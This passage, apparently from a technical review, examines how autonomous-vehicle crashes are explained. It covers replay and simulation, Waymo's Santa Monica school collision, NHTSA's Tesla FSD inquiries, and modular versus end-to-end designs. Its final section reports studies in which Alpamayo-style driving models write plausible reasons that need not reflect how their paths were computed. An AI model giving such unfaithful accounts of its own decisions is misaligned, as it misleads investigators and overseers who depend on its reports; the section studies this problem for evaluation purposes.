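Both studies also use conditions much simpler than street driving. LiteRacer is a lightweight simulator in which one car drives among stationary obstacles. Every run starts from the same position and speed, and only the obstacles can change between runs, so the car's starting speed can never appear in an explanation. The researchers also leave out the order of events. The full theory can distinguish a rock that breaks a bottle from a second rock that would have broken it a moment later, but a model that records only which obstacles were present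 cannot make this distinction.

Even a perfect answer of this kind describes only the surroundings. It can show that three obstacles were enough to make the network crash, but not what in the network made it steer into the third. Once ROCAS, the tool that removed the red truck from the roundabout, has a run without the crash, it also compares the messages between modules in the two runs. This method doesn't work on a single end-to-end network, which has no such messages.

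### Replaying a real incident

After a crash on a real road, investigators can replay the recordings in two ways. In open-loop replay, they feed the recorded sensor data to the software again, but its new decisions don't change the scene. In closed-loop replay, the new decisions change what happens next.

Open-loop replay is reliable until the software's commands differ from those in the recording. Suppose an engineer corrects the classifier and replays the recording of the man with the box, and the software now commands braking one second after he appears instead of two. One second after that command, the car would be 2 metres behind its recorded position, and after another second it would be 6 metres behind. But the recorded images still come from the original positions, so they show the man closer than he would have been. The engineer can conclude that the first braking command comes a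 second sooner, but needs a calculation or a closed-loop simulation to find out whether the car would have stopped in time.

A closed-loop simulation of a modular car can begin at the planner, which receives a list of objects that a program updates as the car moves. This leaves out perception, which is often the part in doubt. In *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System*, Kusano, Beatty and colleagues (2022) criticise earlier simulations that ignored perception or replaced it with a simple correction factor. Their reason is that sensor noise can affect how a system performs in an emergency.

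Kusano and colleagues describe how Waymo recorded sensor data mostly on a closed test track, using mannequins in place of pedestrians where the test was too dangerous for people. Engineers could then change other road users' positions or speeds to make the situation more urgent. For scenes that were too dangerous or impractical to stage, they generated artificial sensor data that imitated the range, field of view and noise of the real sensors. They checked the simulator by comparing its outcomes with those of the same software on the test track. This supports using the simulator for similar scenes, but an investigator would still have to show that it is valid for the crash in question.

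Neural rendering is a newer way to produce the missing sensor data. A program fits a 3D model to the recorded images and lidar points, then computes what the cameras would have recorded from a different position. One common technique stores the scene in a neural network that gives the colour and density at each point. Another builds the scene from millions of soft coloured blobs.

The results are most trustworthy near the recorded path, so replays of earlier braking deserve more confidence than replays of swerving. A car that brakes sooner stays on that path and reaches each point later, so its cameras have already recorded the street from nearly every position it will occupy. A replay of swerving needs views that no camera recorded.

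To remove the cardboard box, the renderer also has to invent the man's chest and arms, which the box hid from the cameras. If the classifier then labels him a pedestrian, the cause may be the missing box or the invented body. The engineer should first render the scene with the box still there and check that the label remains "static object". A second test could replace the box with a different one, rendered in the same way, to see whether artificial pixels alone change the label.

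Other road users have to be simulated too, since a driver behind the car may react when it brakes. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) describes simulations of what would have happened if a test driver had not taken over. Waymo used models of human collision avoidance to generate the other road users' responses, with different models for pedestrians, cyclists and heavy trucks. It simulated only the short period after the takeover, because behaviour over longer periods is harder to predict. The models gave one fixed response to each situation, although real drivers' responses vary.

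Howard, Hawes and Kunze (2025), in *Generating Causal Explanations of Vehicular Agent Behavioural Interactions with Learnt Reward Profiles*, try to infer from a driver's actual choice how much weight that driver gave to things such as speed, following distance and staying in lane. To test whether one car's overtaking made another slow down, they simulate what the second driver would have done if the first car had carried on as before. Inferring the second driver's priorities makes the counterfactual more specific to the incident, but nobody can check them against the driver's real ones, and one recorded choice may fit several sets of priorities.

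### When the same scene ends differently

Both obstacle studies assume that an unchanged scene always ends the same way. Driving software is often less repeatable, because random numbers in a planner or small differences in timing can turn a collision into a near miss. The Volvo mining truck, for instance, drove onto the edge of the ramp in only some of the repeated runs.

Suppose the unchanged scene with the man and his box ends in a collision in eight runs out of ten. An engineer removes the box, runs the scene once, and gets no collision. That would happen one time in five even if the box made no difference. Five runs in a row without a collision would happen by luck only about one time in 3,000, so they are much better evidence that the box mattered.

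Showing that a change prevents the crash takes more runs if the crash was unlikely to begin with. If the unchanged scene ends in a collision only one time in ten, the engineer needs 29 collision-free runs of the changed scene before the probability of getting them by luck falls below the usual threshold of 5 percent. Repeating each run ten times would also increase the guided search for causes from 399 runs to almost 4,000.

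When outcomes vary randomly, investigators can answer the but-for question only with probabilities. They can report, for example, that a change lowers the collision rate from 80 percent to 5 percent, but not that it would certainly have prevented this collision.

### A child in Santa Monica

After a crash, companies often make a different comparison, in which they keep the scene and replace the car's driving system with a simulated human driver. Waymo did this within days of a collision with a child in January 2026. The case shows that the result depends heavily on which human driver is simulated and when the simulation starts.

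NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), released in March, is the safety board's first account of the crash. At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January, a Waymo car that had just dropped off a passenger in front of an elementary school turned left and drove north, empty, at 17 mph (27 km/h). Five vehicles were queuing at a stop sign in the opposite lane. A nine-year-old girl got out of the last one, moved toward its front, and crossed quickly between it and the large SUV ahead. The Waymo braked but hit her near its front-right headlight. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries. A remote-assistance worker in Michigan called the emergency services.

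The speed limit was 25 mph (40 km/h), but a stretch with a 15 mph limit had ended about 40 feet (12 metres) earlier. The board had not determined the cause and described its findings as preliminary. Accounts also differ on some details. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), which opened the regulator's own inquiry, the girl ran out from behind a double-parked SUV rather than from a queue. The document also mentions other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. Santa Monica Daily Press' *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo-student collision near elementary school* reports preliminary information from police that she crossed outside an available crosswalk and away from the guard.

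Waymo's own account, *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), published in January, states that the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph (10 km/h) before contact. According to the company's "peer-reviewed model", a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph (23 km/h). Waymo said the difference demonstrated its system's safety benefit.

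The post doesn't name the model, but it was probably NIEON ("non-impaired, eyes on the conflict"), which Waymo has used as its benchmark for years. Kusano and colleagues explain that NIEON's response time rises linearly with the time a surprising event takes to unfold, so the model responds fastest to abrupt events. Waymo fitted this relationship to data on human drivers who had their eyes on the road. It then shifts the line up or down to set how quickly the benchmark driver responds, and uses a quicker driver for conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists.

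In some ways this is a demanding benchmark. NIEON is never distracted, and Kusano and colleagues acknowledge that no human driver performs at that level. Their simulation also runs braking, swerving left and swerving right, then uses whichever turns out best, while a real driver has to choose without knowing the outcome. In *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026) ran NIEON and Waymo's system through 16 conflicts reconstructed from fatal crashes. NIEON reduced serious injury risk by 84 percent, and Waymo's system reduced it by 93 percent.

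The Santa Monica figure is sensitive to small timing differences, though. If the car and the modelled human both brake at 8 metres per second squared, the human only has to start braking about a quarter of a second later than the car to make contact at 14 mph instead of 6. Waymo's post gives neither the response time nor the braking force behind its estimate, so outsiders can't check whether that delay is reasonable.

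It is also unclear when to start timing a driver's response. *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) notes that real traffic conflicts often have no clear event to "start the clock". In Santa Monica, timing might start when any part of the girl became visible, or when enough of her was visible for a person to recognise a child about to cross. Some drivers would have become more alert as soon as they saw the queue outside the school.

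### A quicker driver or a slower car

Philip Koopman's main objection, in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, is that a model like NIEON measures only the response to a visible conflict. It leaves out whether the driver should have been more cautious before the girl appeared. He writes that a child stepping out between vehicles at drop-off time is not an exotic event, and that a careful and competent driver would have adjusted to the risk. He told Axios (*Robot vs. human*, 2026) that such a driver might even have taken another route.

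Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo also separate avoiding a conflict from responding well once in one, and state that they studied only the second. *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), a survey, sets a higher standard for a reference driver, who should recognise a risk early enough to avoid an unnecessarily intense response. By that standard, a simulation that starts at 17 mph beside a line of stopped cars is incomplete, because it doesn't test whether the driver would have recognised the risk earlier.

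The published speeds give a rough estimate of how much slower the car would have had to be going to avoid hitting the girl. Braking at a constant rate over a given distance reduces the square of a car's speed by the same amount, whatever its initial speed. Slowing from 17 mph to 6 mph reduces it by 17² − 6², or 253. The square of 15 is only 225, so a car braking equally hard from the same point at 15 mph would have stopped just before reaching her. The same is true of any speed below about 15.9 mph, the square root of 253.

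The 15 mph limit ended about 12 metres before the point of impact. If it had continued past that point and the car had kept to it, the car would probably not have hit her. By a similar calculation, the modelled human, who responds more slowly, would have had to approach at roughly 12 to 14 mph to stop in time. Although slow for a street with a 25 mph limit, that speed is reasonable where children are getting out of cars.

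Waymo's comparison may therefore be right, since a human who drove past the queue at 17 mph would probably have hit the girl harder. But it can't support the broader suggestion that the car drove more safely than a careful person would have, because it assumes that person would have been driving at the car's speed. NHTSA is investigating whether the car was appropriately cautious near the school and kept to the posted limits.

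Waymo has since introduced a model, ReD, that could in principle address it. Waymo (2026) explains that NIEON represents when a human might react, while ReD also represents how a driver updates expectations, chooses a manoeuvre and anticipates trouble. ReD is based on *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026), in which a simulated driver compares what is happening with what it expected and preferred, and makes a new plan when the mismatch has built up far enough.

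The tests of the model covered three situations: a car ahead braking hard, an oncoming car crossing into the driver's lane, and a car turning out of a side road without giving way. The model was tuned on the first two and left unchanged for the third, where its median response times were generally within 0.2 seconds of those of people in a driving simulator. That is a good result without tuning, but an error of 0.2 seconds would account for most of the gap between 6 and 14 mph in Santa Monica. Each situation involved only one other car and no pedestrians.

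ReD's choices also vary from run to run. In one version of the side-road test, it usually collided but sometimes steered away early enough to avoid the crash. A fair comparison for Santa Monica would therefore give a range of impact speeds, and probably some runs without contact. Waymo has released the research code for non-commercial use, so outside researchers could run this comparison if they had the positions and speeds of everyone involved.

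Degrees of responsibility would not settle the argument. On the published facts, changing the girl's decision to cross there, the SUV that hid her or the car's speed would probably have prevented the crash on its own, so each would have a responsibility of 1. Deciding which of them should have been different requires a standard of reasonable conduct, which is different for a nine-year-old than for a company that sends cars past schools.

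Some of the remaining questions are factual. Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser at NHTSA, told Axios that Waymo should share its video, including footage of what the girl was doing before she emerged. The car's speed record would also help explain why it was traveling at 17 mph. It may have been driving well below the limit because its software had detected the children and the queue, or it may have been speeding up after leaving the 15 mph stretch, which would have taken only gentle acceleration.

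## Is a system learned end to end harder to explain than a modular one?

*Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel, 2024) reports that the car industry generally sees a trade-off in which modular systems are easier to trace but end-to-end systems perform better because training adjusts every stage toward the final task. This claim combines several questions that can have different answers: how well each design drives, whether an investigator can locate a failure, whether an engineer can repeat the run, and whether anyone can repair the fault without introducing new ones.

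### How well each design drives

The first argument for end-to-end training is that modules can discard information that later modules need. Suppose the classifier rates the man with the cardboard box as 55 percent likely to be a static object and 45 percent likely to be a pedestrian. If it passes on only the label "static object", nothing in the planner's input indicates that the car should slow down. A network trained as a whole can preserve that uncertainty through to the planned path, and it will tend to slow if the human drivers in its training data slowed in similar scenes.

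Separate modules also have separate goals. Engineers usually train a detector to place every object accurately, so misplacing a parked car far behind the vehicle can count as heavily as misplacing a pedestrian ahead. End-to-end training penalises an error only as much as it worsens the driving. Errors also accumulate from module to module, and a planner that engineers developed with perfect object lists may perform badly with the imperfect ones it gets on the road. *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* (Holtz, Hanselmann and colleagues, 2026) lists all of these as weaknesses of the traditional design.

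Perception and planning goals can still conflict when a network is trained jointly. *Unified Prediction and Planning via Conflict-Aware Disjoint Parameter Training* (2026) applied a method to HiP-AD, a recent end-to-end driving network, to keep these goals from interfering with each other. The network then drove better in simulation, which suggests that the goals had been in conflict before.

Holtz and colleagues, who work at Mercedes-Benz and the Max Planck Institute for Informatics, tested their network, BevAD, in closed loop on Bench2Drive, a benchmark of 220 short drives in the CARLA simulator. BevAD used only cameras and learned purely by imitating a rule-based program that had access to the simulator's true state. It succeeded on 72.7 percent of the routes, which was among the best results at the time but still means it failed on about 60. Each route contains one scenario that tests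 a particular driving skill, so the failure rate is weak evidence of how often BevAD would fail on ordinary roads.

Hand-written planning can still do well when perception errors are removed. *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) gave two planners the true positions of the objects in the cameras' view and tested them in 16-second simulations based on real recordings. PDM-Closed, which follows hand-written rules, succeeded in 89.7 percent of them, and the learned Diffusion Planner in 56.8 percent. Other road users repeated their recorded movements without reacting to the car. The scoring probably also favoured PDM-Closed, which chooses its path using checks much like those in the score. Neither planner is end-to-end, and the simulations differ from Bench2Drive's, so the 89.7 percent here is not comparable with the 72.7 percent on Bench2Drive.

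Readable outputs seem to do little harm to driving performance. *Do Better Visual Representations Always Lead to Better End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2026) trained a planner called TransFuser with and without the extra task of labelling the scene and detecting other road users. Across several versions, driving scores ranged from 88.8 to 89.3 with the extra task and from 86.4 to 89.1 without it. A developer could therefore keep these outputs for investigators with almost no loss in performance. But a developer who already has a good version without them would gain little performance by adding them, and so would need another reason to do so.

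Mirzaie and Rosenhahn (2025), in *Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, found that interpretability and driving performance can support each other, which is evidence against a strict trade-off between them. They trained a network so that its internal features responded to distinct, small regions of the image, and it committed fewer infractions in CARLA than leading competitors. The features show which regions contributed to a command, though they are less useful to an investigator than a list of objects.

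Safety records from public roads can't settle the matter, because companies that differ in architecture also differ in their sensors, maps, cities and use of human supervision.

### Locating, repeating and repairing a failure

Modular systems have a clearer advantage after something goes wrong, because an engineer can read the messages between modules and replace a message to see what changes. *Beyond the Benchmark* replaced the detector's entire output with the true objects. Diffusion Planner still failed in 43 percent of the simulations, so no improvement to the detector could have fixed those failures.

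Ullrich and colleagues explain that fixed interfaces also let engineers verify each module independently and update one without verifying the whole system again, as long as each performs to its specification. For example, an engineer could test a new classifier on thousands of pictures of people carrying boxes without driving a car.

Modular systems can be harder to explain in practice than their design suggests. Many modules are themselves learned networks, as opaque inside as any other. The interfaces between modules also carry only the information that somebody thought to include. For example, a message format with fields for position, speed and label has no field for recording that a large box is hiding a person's body. An investigator who reads the log will find nothing to indicate that the missing fact mattered.

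Newer modular systems also send information between modules in both directions. A car may plan to continue because it predicts that a man will wait, and predict that he will wait because it plans to continue. Ullrich and colleagues warn that this circular reasoning can lead to unwanted behaviour even when every value passed between the modules is permissible. Testing each module separately would not reveal the problem.

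The two designs are more evenly matched when it comes to repeating a run. An engineer can rerun a modular planner from a small object list, whereas rerunning an end-to-end network requires the full sensor data and settings. With those in hand, though, the network's run may be easier to reproduce exactly, because the network performs one fixed calculation per frame. A modular car may run dozens of programs whose messages arrive in a slightly different order each time.

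The two designs differ most in how engineers repair them. In a modular system, an engineer can change the rule that let a label override a measured speed. The change can have side effects, since someone may have tuned the planner's margins to compensate for the old mistakes. An end-to-end network usually has no such rule to edit, so engineers change the training data and retrain.

*CorrectAD* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes how driving companies usually respond to a failure. Product managers receive a report of it and specify what data is needed, then a data team collects and labels similar scenes for the training set. This often takes weeks and costs thousands of dollars per scenario. The researchers, from Westlake University, the carmaker Li Auto and Tianjin University, automated the process with a vision-language model that diagnoses the failure and writes a request for data,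 and a video generator that produces artificial scenes to match.

Retraining on these scenes corrected 62.5 percent of failure cases on nuScenes, a public driving dataset, and 49.8 percent on a company dataset. The rest persisted even though the retraining targeted them. The planner UniAD's average collision rate on nuScenes fell from 0.31 to 0.19 percent. The paper also reports a 27 percent reduction in collisions on the company data, but this may be an error. Its main results include no collision rate for that dataset, and the average path error fell by the same percentage, from 0.85 to 0.62 metres.

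A repaired network can do better on average and still fail in scenes that the old one handled correctly, so an engineer has to rerun those scenes, preferably in closed loop. Open-loop tests can miss large changes in driving performance. When Holtz and colleagues gave their planner a less detailed view of the scene, a grid of 25 by 15 cells instead of 100 by 100, its success in closed-loop driving rose from 36 to 57 percent, but its average path error in open-loop tests hardly moved, from 1.45 to 1.43 metres. They suspect that the more detailed grid had let the planner memorise landmarks from its training routes instead of learning how to drive. A repair that taught the network such a shortcut could pass an open-loop test and fail on the road.

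### Where a displayed object list comes from

How much a displayed box explains in a jointly trained system depends on where the network produces it, so readable outputs don't guarantee the advantages of both modular and end-to-end designs.

In UniAD, planning comes after detection and prediction and works largely from the internal numbers behind the boxes. *PARA-Drive* (Weng, Ivanovic and colleagues, 2024), a research design from Nvidia, puts perception, prediction and planning side by side. All three branches read the same features, a grid of learned numbers that represents the scene from above, and none depends on another's output. The system can switch off branches while the car is driving, which makes its computation nearly three times as fast.

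The object list on a screen may therefore come from a side branch that the planner never used. BevAD also has a detection branch that helps shape the shared features during training, but its planner works independently of that branch. If the branch detected the man, the shared features contained information about him, but this doesn't show that the planner used it.

Some planners, such as *GGDriver* (2026), have no such branch. They learn without perception labels, for example by scoring their own candidate paths for driving quality.

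| Design | What an engineer can read | What the planner works from |
|---|---|---|
| Modular | Object list and forecasts | The same list and forecasts |
| Joint, in sequence (UniAD) | Boxes and forecasts decoded from internal numbers | Mostly the internal numbers |
| Joint, in parallel (PARA-Drive, BevAD) | Boxes from a side branch | Shared features |
| No perception labels (GGDriver) | The candidate paths and their scores | Image features |

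### Testing whether the plan depends on the object

An engineer can test whether a detected object influenced the plan by altering the intermediate output and running the planning part again. Suppose the network produced a box around a man and planned to brake. The engineer deletes only the internal numbers used to produce the box. If the new plan no longer includes braking, the network was braking for the man. If the plan doesn't change, the network was either braking for something else, such as a red light behind him, or using information about him that the engineer had failed to delete.

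In a parallel design, erasing only the displayed box doesn't change the plan, because the planner never receives the box. Deleting internal numbers can disturb the network in ways unrelated to the man, so the engineer should also delete something irrelevant, such as a parked car on another street, and compare the effects.

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CADET*, ran a test of this kind on SparseDrive, a published end-to-end planner that works from the 50 objects it has detected most confidently. They blanked out 4,016 objects, one at a time, across 81 frames of real driving and measured how much the planned path changed. They used a formula based on each object's position, speed and type to decide whether it could physically have mattered. Removing a relevant object changed the path by 4.6 percent on average, and removing an irrelevant one by 0.5 percent. SparseDrive's plans therefore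 depend on the objects it detects, and mostly on the relevant ones.

The results for single frames were less reassuring. The most influential irrelevant object in each frame changed the path by 4.8 percent on average, about as much as a typical relevant object. Part of this comes from comparing the largest of roughly 40 values with an average, so it doesn't mean the planner was regularly confused. But a good average is little help to an investigator who has to explain one particular moment.

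The formula relies on the boxes, speeds and labels that the network itself produced, which is a weakness when explaining a crash. If the network had wrongly placed the man at a standstill beside the road, the formula would have rated him irrelevant, and the method could have flagged any braking for him as a mistake. Guo and colleagues do show that some outside standard of relevance is needed. In artificial scenes, they gave a simple planner deliberate faults, such as braking for mailboxes. When they flagged objects by influence alone, only 34 percent were ones the planner should have ignored, because real hazards also have a strong influence. With the formula, the figure was 95 percent.

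Another way to test dependence is to change what the network has predicted about an object instead of deleting the object. In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026), Jeon, Kim and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, to read another vehicle's future position from a driving model's internal numbers. They then shifted those numbers toward a different predicted position, such as one in the car's own path, and used a second probe to check whether the car's plan changed. The plan changed in 36 of 59 cases for a model trained by imitation, 37 of 58 for one trained by reinforcement learning, and 40 of 64 for a traffic-prediction model called SMART.

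In nearly four cases out of ten, the prediction changed but the plan didn't. An investigator who found a wrong prediction in a log and blamed the plan on it could therefore easily be mistaken. However, the probes read the plan from inside the model, so a changed reading doesn't necessarily mean the vehicle would drive differently. The models also received object data instead of camera images, so the figures don't cover perception.

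The probes were more useful for finding when a failure occurred. In simulated collisions, the imitation-trained model's internal signal for the nearby vehicle stayed weak until about one second before impact, too late to avoid the collision. The reinforcement-learning model showed a similar pattern, but it rarely crashed, so there was less data. Although the network has no modules, this gives something like an answer to which part failed, namely that the prediction came too late. Getting that answer requires access to the network's internal numbers, which no crash recorder stores.

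Researchers have applied the same logic to written reasons. *Seeing Is Not Steering* (2026) and *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) both altered what a language model stated and checked whether the planned path changed to match.

### What developers put around the network

Commercial designs are harder to classify than research ones because companies describe them in general terms. Waymo says it pairs a jointly trained model with a separate layer that checks the model's paths. Tesla has moved furthest toward a single network, and the British developer Wayve has also built its software around one learned driving model.

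Mobileye, an Israeli supplier of driving systems, has promoted explicit safety rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety since 2017. These are formulas for quantities such as the minimum distance to a car ahead, given both cars' speeds, a response time and assumed braking limits. Nvidia describes its software for the Mercedes-Benz CLA as an end-to-end driving system with a conventional one running alongside it as a safeguard. PARA-Drive is a research design, so Nvidia's product may not have the same internal structure.

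A rule-based layer is valuable to investigators whether or not it improves safety. If it records the path it received, the rule it applied and the result, they can establish why it let a dangerous path through without explaining the network that proposed the path. But the rules need a list of objects. If that list comes from the same network, the layer also uses the network's label for the man, "static object", and will approve a path past him at full speed. Investigators should therefore check where the layer gets its list of objects before they call it independent.

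### Tesla's Full Self-Driving under investigation

US regulators have spent more than two years investigating crashes involving Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's camera-based driver assistance system. Their published files give a fair idea of what outsiders can establish about a mostly learned system. Most of their findings describe how the system behaved rather than why.

The longest inquiry concerns glare, dust and other conditions that reduce visibility. NHTSA opened it in October 2024 after four reported crashes. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the agency wanted to know whether FSD could detect such conditions and respond properly, whether similar crashes had happened, and what Tesla had changed in the software, when and why. On 18 March 2026 it upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis, which covers about 3.2 million vehicles.

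Much of the inquiry focuses on what NHTSA calls the degradation detection system, which is supposed to detect when the cameras can't see well enough and warn the driver. This focus is sensible because the system has a stated purpose, and investigators can check whether it achieves that purpose without knowing how the rest of the network works. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash.

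NHTSA found further crashes in Tesla's responses, and in each one FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. This finding concerns an intermediate output, but the agency does not say what record it is based on. If the record came from a side branch, it would be good evidence that something was wrong with perception but weaker evidence of what information the planner received. The finding also leaves open whether the vehicle was invisible in the camera images or visible but missed. Anyone with the original images could check that.

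The case is not a clean test of end-to-end design either. The one fatal crash among the nine on NHTSA's list happened on 28 November 2023, before Tesla released version 12, the first with a single network. The car was therefore probably running older software that contained many hand-written rules. NHTSA's summary doesn't list the software version for any of the nine crashes.

Tesla began developing an update to the detection function on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it, but would not have changed the other six. Tesla has the most at stake in this analysis, and the three crashes might still have happened with the update. When NHTSA opened the engineering analysis, it still did not know when Tesla had deployed the update or which vehicles had it. It also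 planned to examine six more recent incidents.

The number of crashes is also uncertain. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from uniformly identifying crashes with FSD engaged, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting. Separately, NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025) asked about numerous crashes that Tesla had reported several months or more after they happened.

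On 7 October 2025, NHTSA opened a second investigation, covering about 2.9 million vehicles, into traffic violations such as driving through red lights and entering opposing lanes (*Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged*, 2025). Carrier Management (2025) reported that the agency was reviewing 58 reports, which included 14 crashes and 23 injuries. In six of the reports, a Tesla approached a red light, continued into the junction and was then involved in a crash.

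A car may run a red light because its software missed the light, read the light for another lane, or registered the right light and planned a path through the junction anyway. In a modular car, the logged state of the light would help an engineer tell these failures apart. In an end-to-end car, any failure after perception would still be possible even if the driver's display showed the light correctly, and the engineer would have to change the light in the recorded images and see whether the plan changed.

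NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), a letter of 3 December, describes the aim as assessing whether FSD can accurately detect traffic signals, signs and lane markings and respond to them appropriately. This wording implies that detection and response are separate steps, and such steps are easier to investigate separately in a modular system than in a single network. According to Asianet Newsable, the agency asked for the number of equipped vehicles, the miles they had travelled, complaints, incident reports and Tesla's view of what caused or contributed to each incident. NHTSA (2026) later extended the deadline for part of the response from 19 January to 23 February.

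Several of the original violations took place at one junction in Joppa, Maryland. EVMagz reported that Tesla told regulators it had "taken action to address the issue at this intersection". Tesla's submissions to the agency were heavily redacted. Repeated failures at one junction suggest a local cause, such as unusually placed traffic lights. The public can't tell whether Tesla corrected a map, added a special rule or retrained the network on pictures of the junction. The difference matters because a corrected map entry for Joppa wouldn't fix the problem at other junctions with the same layout.

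In June 2026, NHTSA opened a special investigation after a Tesla using an automated driving feature hit a house in Texas at high speed and killed a 76-year-old woman inside, according to ABC News' *Top auto regulator opens special probe* (2026). In October, the agency was reviewing a petition that accused Tesla's Robotaxis of speeding in active school zones. The agency estimated the fleet at about 1,000 vehicles, Lambert reported in *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones* (2026).

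If the accusation is right, the cars may have missed the signs or failed to work out that the lower limit was in force. They may also have learned to speed from human drivers, who often speed. In a modular car, an engineer could look up the speed limit the planner was using. With a network trained by imitation, the engineer would have to change the sign in the recorded images, rerun the network and see whether the planned speed changed.

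## Can a driving model's written reasons be trusted as evidence?

Some driving models write down a reason each time they plan a path. That reason explains the car's behavior only if it is faithful, meaning that it reflects the process that produced the behavior. If a speeding car's log contained a faithful sentence such as "keep speed, no school zone ahead", investigators would not need to edit the school zone sign out of the images and rerun the network. But a sentence can describe the street correctly and match what the car did even if it had no influence on the car's actions.

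### How Alpamayo writes a reason and plans a path

Many of the studies of this problem use Alpamayo, Nvidia's family of open vision-language-action models. Nvidia's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes the design. A language model receives camera images, the car's recent motion and a text prompt, then writes a short reason, such as "Slow down for the red traffic light ahead since it is red." A smaller network, the action expert, then turns random numbers into a path. It starts from random control values and repeatedly applies

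a_{t+δ} = a_t + δ · v(a_t, o, Reason),

where v is a correction the network has learned to make, o stands for the images and the car's motion, and Reason is the written text. The result is 64 pairs of acceleration and curvature, one for each tenth of a second, which the software converts into positions.

The formula includes both o and Reason. According to *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026), each layer of the action expert can use the language model's stored numbers for the whole sequence, both images and text. Information about a cyclist can therefore affect the planned path through the written reason or directly from the images.

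Writing the reason takes 70 of the 99 milliseconds that the model needs for each plan. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey, notes that long written reasoning is too slow for real-time driving, which gives developers a motive to move the reasoning into the network's hidden states. Investigators of a crash involving such a car would have no written reasons to examine.

Nvidia used 700,000 short driving clips to teach the model to write reasons. People checked or wrote roughly a tenth of the labels, and language models such as GPT-5 produced the rest. Annotators looked for causes only in the two seconds before each decision, which kept later events out of the reason. They then watched the next six seconds to see what the driver did. But each label is still an observer's account of someone else's driving, so the model learns to write reasons that an observer would find convincing.

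Nvidia then used reinforcement learning to make the text and the path agree. A rule-based check converts the path into simple actions, such as "gentle decelerate" or "steer left", and extracts the intended action from the text. The model gets a reward of 1 if the two actions match in both speed and steering, and 0 otherwise. Another model scores the text from 0 to 5 against a reference reason. The table gives the results for a small research version.

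| Training | Text score | Agreement of text and path |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 3.1 | 0.62 |
| With a reward for good text | 4.5 | 0.53 |
| With rewards for good text and agreement | 4.5 | 0.85 |
| With a safety reward as well | 4.4 | 0.83 |

In the second row, the text improved greatly but agreed with the path less often. Anyone who read only the text would have thought the model had become easier to explain.

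The agreement reward corrected this, but it compares the stated action with the path and does not check the stated cause. "Slow down for the cyclist" matches a slowing path even if the network slowed for a red light. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) shows formally that consistency between reasons and path is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient, because a model can write consistent reasons and still compute its path without using them. The paper also compares 200 pairs of outputs from Alpamayo models with and without reinforcement learning. The training often improved the path even where the text stayed the same or got worse.

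The newest Alpamayo model, Alpamayo 2 Super, combines a 32-billion-parameter language model with a 2-billion-parameter action expert, according to Nvidia. The company released its weights in August 2026 (Nvidia's *LLM Info*). GamesBeat's *Nvidia unveils Alpamayo 2 Super AI model for safer robotaxis* describes it as a teacher model from which developers can derive smaller models to run in vehicles. The faithfulness studies below tested the earlier R1 and 1.5 versions, and a smaller model derived from Alpamayo 2 Super could behave differently from those versions and from Alpamayo 2 Super itself.

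### Before, alongside or afterwards

Alpamayo generates its written reason before it plans the path, and the reason is an input to that planning. If the text is logged with a timestamp, the log proves that those words were available to the action expert at that time. An investigator can also replace the words and see whether the path changes.

Other models produce the text alongside the path. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) left one such model, OmniDrive, out of their tests in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* because its planner doesn't take the written reasoning as input. If OmniDrive writes that a cyclist is ahead, that is good evidence that the cameras were not blinded, but, like a box from a side branch, it doesn't show that the planner used this information.

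After an incident, anyone with the recording can also give it to a separate, general language model and ask why the car braked. The answer may be a good reading of the recording, but the model has no access to the car's computation, and the recording shows the outcome. *More Than Meets the Eye?* used GPT-4.1 this way to make training data, giving it the scene and a human driver's path and asking it to explain the path. Experts reviewed about 5,000 of the explanations and sent back two. This shows how reliably a capable model can write explanations that experts accept, but not whether the drivers had those reasons. In an inquiry, such text could suggest causes to investigate, but it should carry no more weight than an outside expert's first impression. Investigators could take Nvidia's precaution of asking the model for possible causes before showing it what the car did.

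Questioning the car's own model after the crash has a similar weakness, because each answer comes from a new computation. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested ten driving models and three general ones on 7,285 questions about real street scenes. A typical question was whether the car would still have proceeded if the light had been red. The best model got 70.6 percent right, and four did worse than chance. Models that answered better did not plan more accurate paths for the altered scenes. Thirteen models are too few to rule out a modest relationship, but the result gives investigators no reason to treat a model's answers as a guide to its driving.

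### Changing the words

An engineer can test whether text generated before the path affects it by changing the text, keeping the images, the car's motion and the random seed fixed, and comparing the new path with the old one. Deleting the text shows whether the path depends on having any text at all. Replacing it with a contrary decision shows whether the meaning matters. A paraphrase with the same meaning serves as the control, since a network may react to any change of wording.

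Manalu and colleagues did this with four models on real driving scenes. The table gives the average distance in metres between matching points on the old and new paths, after subtracting the effect of a paraphrase. For scale, the last column shows the effect of blanking the cameras.

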